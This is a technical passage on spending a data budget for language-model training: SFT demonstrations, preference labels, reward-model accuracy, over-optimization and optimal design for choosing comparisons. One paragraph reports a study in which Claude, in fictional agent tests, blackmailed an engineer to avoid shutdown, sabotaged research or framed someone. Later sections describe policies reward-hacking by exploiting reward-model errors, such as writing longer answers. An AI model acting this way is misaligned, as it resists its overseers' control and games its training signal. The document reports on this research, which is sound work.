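Held-out demonstrations are ones the team keeps out of training. The loss on them eventually rises when a model overfits, even while its accuracy is still improving. This measure can't compare different datasets, because a change in the style of the demonstrations changes the loss too. Pass@64 has no such restriction. To estimate it, one samples $n$ answers to each problem, counts the $c$ right ones and averages

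$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. Kang and colleagues used 256 answers. A problem that the model solves in 4 of 256 attempts adds only 1.6% to pass@1 but 69% to pass@64, so the measure gives credit for rare successes that GRPO can reinforce.

Each correlation comes from just 10 to 17 models, all tested on mathematics. Pass@64 also needs a program to check thousands of answers, so it can't be used for most open-ended writing. For such writing, a team can measure variety directly, as Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*. They track entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about its next token, and self-BLEU, which is how much wording several of its answers share. Results after reinforcement learning were consistently better when SFT stopped at peak variety than at peak accuracy.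 They also found that a model can drift too far from its base model before the usual signs of overfitting appear, so a team relying on held-out loss may notice too late.

Stopping early isn't always right, however. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared a model given one pass of SFT with the best-scoring SFT model they could find, both before and after GRPO. They used 5,000 demonstrations for mathematics and 500 for tool use, all written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

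| Training | Mathematics (AMC) | Tool use (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of SFT | 42.5 | 34.0 |
| Best SFT model | 55.9 | 69.8 |
| GRPO alone | 52.1 | 77.1 |
| One pass of SFT, then GRPO | 52.5 | 77.2 |
| Best SFT model, then GRPO | 58.4 | 76.1 |

In mathematics, the model with the higher SFT score stayed ahead. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, compared with 659 for the model's own, and the model's accuracy fell at first as it learned the unfamiliar style. One pass of training apparently left it partway through this change. In tool use, one SFT score was twice the other, but the final scores were nearly equal, and GRPO without any demonstrations did just as well. The money for those 500 demonstrations would have been wasted, and the team couldn't have predicted this from the SFT scores.

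The clearest evidence against worrying about memorization comes from *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* by Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about invented people and ran GRPO from four points in its SFT. Results after GRPO improved as the SFT loss fell from 0.44 to about 0.05, and were no worse when the loss reached 0.0004, where the model had nearly memorized its demonstrations. The model's entropy had fallen by almost half since the previous checkpoint, which should have been a bad sign under the variety rule.

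This may be because each of those questions has essentially one correct chain of facts, so a model loses little by settling on one way to answer. The demonstrations were also numerous, about 90,000, and GRPO then used a different kind of question. Competition mathematics problems can be solved in several ways, and a small set of purchased demonstrations is easier to overfit. Two or three passes are a sensible default, but a longer run is worth testing when the desired answers are nearly uniform.

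### Several solutions to one prompt

If variety matters, a team might pay several people to answer the same prompt. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of having multiple solutions per problem, using a 1-billion-parameter model they had trained from scratch. Each of their grade-school problems had about 23 correct solutions. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on a single random solution per problem and another on all of them, then ran GRPO on both versions with the same problems.

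SFT on one solution per problem followed by GRPO was no better on pass@1 than GRPO alone once the base model had seen 10 billion tokens of text. SFT on all the solutions gave the best pass@1 when followed by GRPO, and the best pass@8 and pass@32 without GRPO. The different solutions evidently covered approaches the model didn't find by itself.

The comparison isn't a fair guide to spending, since one version had 23 times as many demonstrations as the other. A fairer test would compare 23 solutions to one problem with one solution to each of 23 problems, but the experiment didn't include that. SFT also lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, whether the model had seen one solution or many, while GRPO alone left them almost unchanged.

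GRPO's effect on variety also depended on the training that came before it. GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the base model, but after SFT it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model had little left to discover because it had already seen solutions to the same problems. That is another reason to keep the prompts for the two stages separate, as Raghavendra and colleagues did.

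### Demonstrations that carry over to new situations

Nobody can buy a demonstration for every situation a model will be used in. Some demonstrations change the model's behaviour well beyond the cases they show, and these are worth paying more for.

Cheng and colleagues' main experiment compared demonstrations of a complete task with demonstrations of its component skills. In one question, the model has to give the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model must remember the rest from training, so answering requires both reading facts and recalling them. A model trained directly on such questions got 90% right when the chain of relations was familiar and 18% when it included a new relation, such as "advisor". Other models learned the two skills only separately. After GRPO on the combined questions, these models averaged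 48.8% on new relations, compared with 31.5% for models whose demonstrations had shown the complete task.

The result held for other model sizes and for a Llama model, though the questions and answers were all built from templates. On new combinations of familiar relations, however, the two kinds of training performed about the same. Still, the result gives a buyer a reason to try simple demonstrations of each skill before commissioning long expert solutions that use all the skills at once.

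The best evidence on behaviour that depends on judgment comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in which the company's model Claude, acting as an agent in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across this test and two others, which covered sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

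They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new responses to the same kind of scenario, with the assistant also explaining its ethical reasons. The best version of this data cut the rate to 3%, and scaling it up to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. A set of only 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma and is never tempted itself, did equally well. The model trained on this smaller set also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

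Revising the responses mattered far more than revising the prompts. A model had drafted each response and then rewritten it to fit Anthropic's written principles. Misbehaviour was 19% without this rewriting, but only 2%, which is within the margin of error, without a similar revision of the prompts. Models did all this writing, so the experiment doesn't show what the same work would cost with people, but it is a good argument for paying an editor to add reasons to correct but bare answers. The editor should keep the writer's approach, because giving every answer the same style could remove the variety that later training needs.

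In a further test on a smaller Claude model, combining such demonstrations with training on documents about the principles produced benefits that persisted through reinforcement learning. Earlier training can also change what a model learns from demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both the same demonstrations, and the models generalized to different values. A demonstration set that worked for one company's model may therefore work differently on another's.

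### The claim that 1,000 examples are enough

Advice to buy few but excellent demonstrations usually goes back to LIMA (2023), by Zhou and colleagues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the paper as showing that a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples can match models trained on more than 50,000 noisy ones. For such a set, the guide recommends covering many kinds of task, checking every answer and mixing short and long responses.

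*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) soon broadened the claim, concluding that quality, not quantity, is the main factor in SFT. Comparing a small clean set with a large noisy one can't show that, because it doesn't test how well 10,000 clean examples would work. The power laws that Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fitted suggest that more good examples keep helping on mathematics and coding, though slowly. LIMA also used no reinforcement learning, so it couldn't show which demonstrations prepare a model for it. A thousand demonstrations is a reasonable first order, since mixtures with preference labels also began to perform best at about that size in the experiments on splitting the budget.

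### Spending the demonstration budget

Before buying demonstrations, the team should sample about 64 answers to each candidate prompt from its current model. If some are right, reinforcement learning can probably improve on them without a demonstration. A demonstration can add the most when all the answers are wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues use SFT this way, to teach the model what reinforcement learning can't.

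The choice between new prompts and more solutions per prompt resembles a problem in survey sampling, where interviewers decide how many people to question in each village. Cochran's textbook gives the best number as

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_S}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}.$$

Here $c_P$ is the cost of a new prompt and $c_S$ the cost of writing one solution. $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much solutions to the same prompt differ in what they teach, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much prompts differ. If a prompt costs $5 and a solution costs $20, $m$ is 1 even if the variation within prompts is four times the variation between them. If the prompt instead costs $80 because an expert has to assemble a realistic case file, $m$ rises to 4. The formula is only an analogy, since a model isn't estimating an average, but it supports buying one solution per prompt unless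 prompts are expensive.

The answers that the team has sampled can show where to depart from this default:

| What the team sees | What to buy |
|---|---|
| The model fails every attempt at a kind of task | New prompts of that kind, starting with the component skills |
| Its attempts all take the same wrong approach | A second solution from a different writer |
| It behaves well in the cases shown but not in slightly different ones | Better writers, or an editor who adds reasons |
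| It succeeds on some attempts | No demonstration; keep the prompt for reinforcement learning |

A team with a large budget can test the options against each other. It can buy three batches for $4,000 each: 160 new prompts with one solution each, 200 extra solutions to old prompts, and 200 rewrites at $20 each. It then adds each batch separately to the same starting set, trains three models, and compares their pass@64 on unused prompts. Batches this small may produce no measurable difference, in which case new prompts remain the safer purchase.

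The demonstration budget is large enough when another batch no longer raises pass@64 and the model succeeds at least occasionally on nearly every kind of prompt. Accuracy after SFT may still be rising then, but that isn't a reason to continue. A test on a small proxy model may overstate how many demonstrations a large one needs. Lambert says the largest of the open Tülu 3 models needed less SFT data, or gained little from much of it, though he cautions that late pretraining now includes so much similar material that the two stages are hard to separate. For open-ended tasks that no program can grade, the best check is a short trial of the next stage. If annotators comparing pairs of the model's answers keep finding a clear winner that the team would want to reinforce, the remaining money should go to preference labels.

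## How much each extra preference label improves the reward model

In a pipeline with a reward model, preference labels improve the final model only through the reward model's scores. Most studies measure only the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, and random guessing would achieve 50%.

### What a doubling of the labels buys

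In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.8 for doubling the model's size.

A year later, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They used about 16,000 comparisons for their reward models. In contrast to the earlier result, doubling the number of comparisons improved accuracy more (about 1.8 points) than doubling the reward model's size (0.4 points).

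The gain also varies by dataset. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on growing portions of four public datasets. The gain was largest on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety, where doubling the data added 2.4 to 4.7 points depending on the model. On all four datasets, the larger models gained less per doubling.

A constant gain per doubling means that each point costs more than the last. If a doubling adds $g$ points, a team that has $n$ labels needs

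$$n\,\big(2^{1/g}-1\big)$$

more labels to gain one point. The table gives the cost at $2 per label, the price used in earlier examples:

| Points gained per doubling | One more point at 10,000 labels | At 40,000 labels | At 160,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (summaries) | $17,600 | $70,200 | $281,000 |
| 1.8 (web answers) | $9,400 | $37,600 | $150,000 |
| 2.4 (SafeRLHF, lowest) | $6,700 | $26,800 | $107,000 |
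| 4.7 (SafeRLHF, highest) | $3,200 | $12,700 | $50,900 |

The figures for summaries and web answers at 160,000 labels are extrapolations well beyond the measured range and are probably too low, because accuracy has a ceiling. Even a perfect reward model can't predict the choice of an annotator who disagrees with the majority. At the 73% agreement of InstructGPT's labelers, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single label 84% of the time if all pairs were equally hard. If annotators were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, it would match only 73% of the time. A team should therefore measure agreement by having two people label a few hundred of the same pairs before it buys more labels to gain another point of accuracy, since its reward model may already be near the limit. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 64,000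 labels, was approaching the accuracy of a single person.

### Comparisons and demonstrations in the same units

*WebGPT* is unusual because it measured the returns on both demonstrations and preference labels. The team trained policies on different-sized subsets of about 6,000 demonstrations. Each doubling raised the policy's score by about 0.13, as measured by a separate reward model trained on other data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.13 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 53% of the time.

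The gain from comparisons is measured in points of accuracy, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But Nakano and colleagues also report results for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. People preferred the largest model's best of 64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, a lead of 0.75. Even if the trend for demonstrations had continued beyond the 6,000 tested, matching this lead would have taken almost six more doublings, to more than 300,000 demonstrations. The first 16,000 comparisons were clearly worth buying, although sampling 64 answers to every question also takes a lot of computing.

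Whether the next 16,000 are worth as much is less clear. For a rough estimate, suppose that the reward model's score and the true quality of an answer follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The reward model then ranks a pair correctly with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

and the gain from best-of-n sampling is proportional to $\rho$. If accuracy is 67%, $\rho$ is 0.5. Another 1.8 points of accuracy raise it to about 0.55, so the lead of 0.75 grows by a tenth, or about 0.07. That is roughly half the gain from doubling the demonstrations.

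When returns are constant per doubling, the equal-return rule becomes very simple. If the score rises by $s_D$ for each doubling of demonstrations and by $s_C$ for each doubling of comparisons, the best split satisfies

$$\frac{c_D n_D}{c_C n_C}=\frac{s_D}{s_C}.$$

If demonstrations cost more, the team would buy fewer of them but spend the same share of its budget on them. With gains of 0.13 for demonstrations and 0.07 for comparisons, demonstrations would get about 65% of the money. That exact share is uncertain because the 0.07 depends on an assumed accuracy and a bell curve chosen for convenience. Still, the estimate gives a reason to doubt that comparisons are always the better purchase once a model has a few thousand demonstrations. Demonstrations may have kept helping here because using a browser is harder to learn than the format of a chat answer.

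### Which labels keep helping

A team can often improve its reward model more by choosing more relevant labels than by increasing their number. Shen and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a collection of ranked answers covering chat, reasoning and safety. Larger training sets often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. About 10,000 examples were often enough, and 10,000 from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. At every size, however, HH-RLHF gave the best results on reasoning, and a third dataset, UltraFeedback, gave the best results on chat.

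When Shen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in 30% of pairs, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. These percentages understate the damage, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. Swapped labels also make the model's scores less decisive. If 90% of people would choose the same answer, swapping 30% of the labels lowers the apparent agreement to 66%.

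Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test of label quality against quantity in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking them, mostly with language models guided by human labels. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while adding checked pairs kept raising its score. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 checked pairs had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

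How annotators worked made a large difference as well. In one round of the project, the same people labelled three similar sets of pairs in different ways, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also a detailed protocol, search engines and other tools | 3.2 |

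The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain could be chance, but the last is unlikely to be. The full protocol beat plain labelling by 2.8 points. At 1.1 points per doubling, a team would need almost six times as many plain labels for the same gain. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a carefully checked label can be worth two or three times the price of a plain one.

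More data improves some kinds of judgment more than others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as the labels. The models steadily improved at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. Larger models also got better at recognizing correct answers in areas such as mathematics and code. Scores on tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. The researchers suspect that these tests reward a style, such as longer answers, while their models became more neutral about style. Skywork's models scored 77.3% on one such test, up from 64.2% for the previous best open model, so models can learn subjective preferences, and votes on a technical forum are probably the wrong labels for teaching them.

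The value of extra labels also depends on the kind of reward model. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge that reads a rubric before comparing two answers. The judge improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples but did not improve further up to 20,000. The rubric already specifies what to look for, so the judge has less to learn from the labels.

### When the policy exploits the score

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs measures how well the reward model compares answers chosen in advance. Policy optimization searches for the answers with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. If an answer scores 2 points above average, its expected true quality is only 1 point above average.

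In practice, quality eventually falls as the score rises, whereas under these assumptions it would keep rising, but more slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to optimize the same reward model to increasing degrees and had people judge the summaries. Quality rose with the score at first, then fell as the score kept rising. This decline is over-optimization, a measurable form of reward hacking.

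To study it without paying for huge numbers of human judgments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a 6-billion-parameter reward model play the part of the people. This "gold" model labelled the pairs, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the gold model then scored the resulting policies. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

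$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence from the starting policy. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how fast errors in the reward model undo the gain. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ with a value of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. A reward model with half the $\beta$ therefore doubles the best achievable gain.

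Gao and colleagues found that more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size barely beat guessing, so a team that runs a pilot with 1,000 labels could wrongly conclude that preference labels are useless for its task. Four passes over a small dataset gave the same gold score as one, whereas a single pass over four times as many labels did much better. Other setups may behave differently, since Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass could help. A second pass costs little, so it is worth trying before ordering more labels.

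Gao and colleagues found no clean formula linking the peak to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. They treat optimization as picking the best item from a random sample on the evidence of comparisons. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

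$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the divergence the policy may use, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If $K$ is the smaller term, the team has stopped optimizing too early, and more labels won't help. If the other term is smaller, further optimization only exploits the reward model's errors.

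They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward. A plain logarithm fit about equally well, at 99.0%, but a straight line explained only 57%. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels contradicted the gold model.

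If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 10,000 to 160,000 labels raises it by only 14%. At $2 a label, the extra labels cost $300,000. The real return could be higher or lower, because the experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A buyer who orders one or two comparisons per prompt starts with far more variety and might find the curve flatter.

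Switching to DPO doesn't prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

### Why accuracy predicts the final policy poorly

Several recent experiments show that a reward model's benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to the final policy, so teams cannot always skip the reinforcement learning when comparing reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes GRPO runs with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation among the trained policies, while accuracy on a benchmark that matched the task explained more than 60%.

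*R-Align* (2026) reports a more dramatic case. Two reward models that write out their judgments had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when trained with one of them. When the same policy was trained with the other, its reward rose just as steadily, but its results on science, code and instruction following collapsed.

A reward model can be perfectly accurate and still train a policy slowly. This happens when reward variance, the spread of its scores across the policy's likely answers, is low (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*). For example, if three answers of clearly different quality score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the model ranks them correctly, but the differences are so small that they hardly change the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance falls, the time needed for a fixed improvement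 grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with an existing reward model standing in for true human preferences. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth copied the true reward's ranking exactly but squeezed the differences between scores. The table shows four of the six:

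| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. Accuracy mattered more over longer training, because the gains from a learned reward model levelled off sooner and could reverse.

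The squeezed model is an artificial case. It was trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. GRPO does, which would probably undo much of the squeezing. The first three rows are more useful for deciding which labels to buy. Someone who looked only at UltraFeedback accuracy would choose the third reward model, but Razin and colleagues found that models like this, accurate on other models' answers and poor on the policy's own, trained the policy badly and tended to cause reward hacking. Moving half the labels to the policy's own answers lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by 0.4 points and raised it on the policy's own answers by 5.3 points.

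The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with the same four public reward models, and different policies did best with different ones. Malik and colleagues found that results can fall sharply if the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Their benchmark predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results less well. This makes sense because best-of-n only needs the reward model to rank the right answer first, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

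Some reward model errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score hardly matters if the policy almost never gives that answer. Unless the answer is one of the best, a wrong score also does little damage if it stays below the policy's average, because training doesn't reinforce answers that score below average. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help if the policy gives that answer often, since a fair score could make the policy settle on it for a long time instead of finding a better one. The researchers built versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do, and these usually predicted how well the trained policy would do better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlation was still sometimes weak, so no measurement of the reward model alone can yet replace a trial run.

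### Testing whether the reward model is the bottleneck

Before buying more preference labels, a team can check whether its reward model fails to identify good answers that the policy already produces. The team samples four answers to each of 200 prompts. An annotator finds the best of each four with three comparisons, and the reward model scores the same four. A second annotator then compares the first annotator's pick with the reward model's top-scoring answer, without knowing which is which. This takes at most 800 judgments, or $1,600 at $2 each.

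If the second annotator clearly prefers the human choices, a better reward model would improve the results. If the choices are about equally good, more labels are unlikely to help much, and the money should go to demonstrations or prompts that lead to better answers. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the test can detect only large gaps. Choosing among four answers is also much weaker optimization than reinforcement learning, so a reward model may pass this test and still fail during that training.

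The team should therefore save several versions of the policy during training and have people compare each with the starting model. If the reward model's score keeps rising while human judgments level off or fall, that is the clearest sign the reward model has reached its limit. Growing answer length is also a warning sign, and it is cheaper to measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score by writing longer answers, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The immediate remedy is to use an earlier version of the policy, at no extra cost.

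Even when the reward model is the bottleneck, new labels may not be the best way to improve it. The team can first train a larger reward model on its existing labels. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, using a larger reward model also raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test by about 3%. The team can then measure the reward model's accuracy on a few hundred newly labeled pairs of answers from the current policy. If accuracy is much lower on these than on older pairs, the existing labels are out of date, and a small batch of labels on the policy's latest answers will probably improve the reward model more than a large batch on older answers.

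If accuracy is equally low on both, the team can train a second reward model on a random half of its labels, run the same policy optimization with each reward model, and have people compare the two policies. If people clearly prefer the policy from the full set, doubling the labels again is likely to help, though probably by a little less. If they can't tell the policies apart, the team should improve its instructions and checking before ordering more labels.

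## Using experimental design to choose comparisons

A team can generate far more pairs of answers than it can afford to label, so it has to choose among them. Statisticians faced the same problem long before language models, in deciding which experiments to run on a limited budget. If the reward has a simple form, the team can use their theory of optimal design to work out exactly which pairs to label.

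### The information in one comparison

The simple form is a weighted sum. The reward model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of $d$ numbers, the features $f(x,y)$, and adds them up with weights $\eta$:

$$R(x,y)=\eta^\top f(x,y)=\eta_1f_1(x,y)+\dots+\eta_df_d(x,y).$$

In a real reward model, the features come from the last layer of a language model. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. The theory treats the features as fixed, so the labels are used only to estimate their weights.

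Let $z=f(x,y_1)-f(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the features of two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the first response with probability $p=\sigma(\eta^\top z)$. Write $Y=1$ if the annotator picks the first response and $Y=0$ otherwise. The log-probability of the label is $Y\log p+(1-Y)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to the weights is $(Y-p)\,z$. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label pins down the weights, is the average of this slope multiplied by itself:

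$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^2\big]\,zz^\top=p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

Here $zz^\top$ is a $d\times d$ table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $z_iz_j$.

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes near-ties more informative. It is 0.25 when people split evenly, 0.09 when 90% of them agree and 0.0099 when 99% do. A comparison with 99% agreement therefore gives about 1/25 as much information as an even split with the same feature difference $z$. Information also increases with the size of that difference, because doubling $z$ quadruples the factor $zz^\top$. Comparing two identical responses gives no information, even though $p$ is 0.5, because $z$ is zero.

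With a single feature, these two factors conflict, because a larger difference also makes the winner more obvious. The information is proportional to $s^2p(1-p)$, where $s$ is the reward gap, and it peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people choose the same response. With several features, a pair can score well on both factors if its differences are large but their effects on the reward cancel out. Suppose one answer is much more accurate and the other much clearer, and people split evenly between them. Their choices show how much accuracy people will give up for clarity, but not whether they value either quality at all, so the team also needs other kinds of pair.

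### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

Information from independent labels adds up. If a team buys $n$ labels and gives pair $i$ a share $w_i$ of them, the total is

$$J=n\sum_i w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top.$$

With enough labels, the variance of the estimated reward gap for any pair $z$ is about $z^\top J^{-1}z$. But each $p_i$ depends on the weights, which the team doesn't know yet. The simplest designs drop $p_i(1-p_i)$ and work with

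$$V(w)=\sum_i w_i\,z_iz_i^\top.$$

A D-optimal design chooses the shares that maximize the determinant of $V$, which minimizes the volume of the ellipsoid of weights that fit the labels reasonably well. A G-optimal design chooses the shares that minimize the highest leverage of any pair in the pool. A pair's leverage, $z_i^\top V^{-1}z_i$, is proportional to the variance of its estimated reward gap, so this design limits the variance of the least certain estimate.

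Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same shares solve both problems, and that the highest leverage in the solution is $d$, the number of features. The maximum can't be lower because the average leverage, weighted by the shares $w_i$, is $d$ in every design. A pair's leverage is also the rate at which the logarithm of the determinant rises as the pair's share grows. If a pair had leverage above $d$, the team could improve the design by moving labels to it from the other pairs. The best design can't be improved this way, so none of its leverages exceed $d$. This is the equal-return rule again, with the log-determinant as the measure of quality.

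Take two features, accuracy and clarity, and three available pairs. In the first, the responses differ only in accuracy, so $z=(1,0)$. In the second, they differ only in clarity, so $z=(0,1)$. In the third, one response is better at both, so $z=(1,1)$. Using the first two pairs equally gives

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det V=\frac14,$$

and giving all three pairs a third of the labels gives

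$$V=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det V=\frac13,\qquad V^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under equal shares, each of the three pairs has leverage 2, the number of features, so this design is optimal by the theorem. If the team labeled only the first two pairs, the third would have leverage 4, and the team would need twice as many labels to predict it equally well. At $2 per label, a $6,000 design with all three pairs gives the same worst-case precision as a $12,000 design with two.

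The calculation treats every pair as equally close. If people found the third pair much easier to judge than the others, its $p(1-p)$ would be smaller and the best share would fall. If some pairs cost more to label, the team should compare leverage per dollar, much as survey statisticians adjust Neyman allocation for expensive interviews.

### Choosing pairs before any labels arrive

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single comparisons to ranked lists. Its method, Dope, takes a set of questions, each with a list of $K$ answers, and calculates how often people should rank each list. It represents a list by the feature differences of all its pairs, and chooses each list's share of the rankings to maximize the determinant. The calculation doesn't use any labels, so a team can run it once and send the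 whole order to the annotators. Some optimal design always uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ different lists, so the number of different lists in the order doesn't have to grow with the pool.

For pairs of answers, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that under the optimal design, the largest squared error in a predicted reward gap falls roughly as $d^2/n$. Random selection can do much worse. In one of their examples, a feature matters in only one of $L$ questions, and the error under random selection falls as $dL/n$. The optimal design gives that question half the labels, but if $L$ is 10,000, 1,000 randomly assigned labels have less than a 10% chance of including it.

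Favoring pairs with unusual features is the right choice if those features matter. But a language model's features can also be unusual because a response is garbled or in the wrong language, and the formula favors those pairs too. A team should therefore inspect the pairs that a design selects most often and cap the number of labels on each.

Mukherjee and colleagues experimented with 2,000 questions from each of two preference datasets. They compressed the output of a text-embedding model into a few numbers per question and per answer, then multiplied these numbers together to get the features. The table shows how many rounds of feedback Dope needed to match the lowest error of the best alternative.

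| Dataset | Feedback in each round | Features | Dope | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | Ranking of five answers | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Choice between two answers | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

A saving of 70% would be very large, but the annotators were simulated. The researchers fitted weights to the datasets' real labels, and the simulated annotators followed those weights exactly. The experiment therefore shows that the design works when its assumptions hold. They left training a language model as a reward model for future work.

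Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start from a similar design but measure simple regret, which is closer to how a team uses a reward model. Simple regret is the largest amount of true reward lost on any prompt when the learned reward is used to pick the best of several responses. Their method, ODPO, computes a nearly optimal design over all available pairs and has the chosen pairs labeled in a single batch. They prove that its simple regret falls roughly as $d/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

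Their analysis also shows that a mediocre answer can be worth including in a comparison, even if the team only wants to use the best ones. Comparing two excellent answers with nearly the same features gives little information about the model's weights, while a comparison that involves a mediocre answer may help estimate a weight that is still uncertain.

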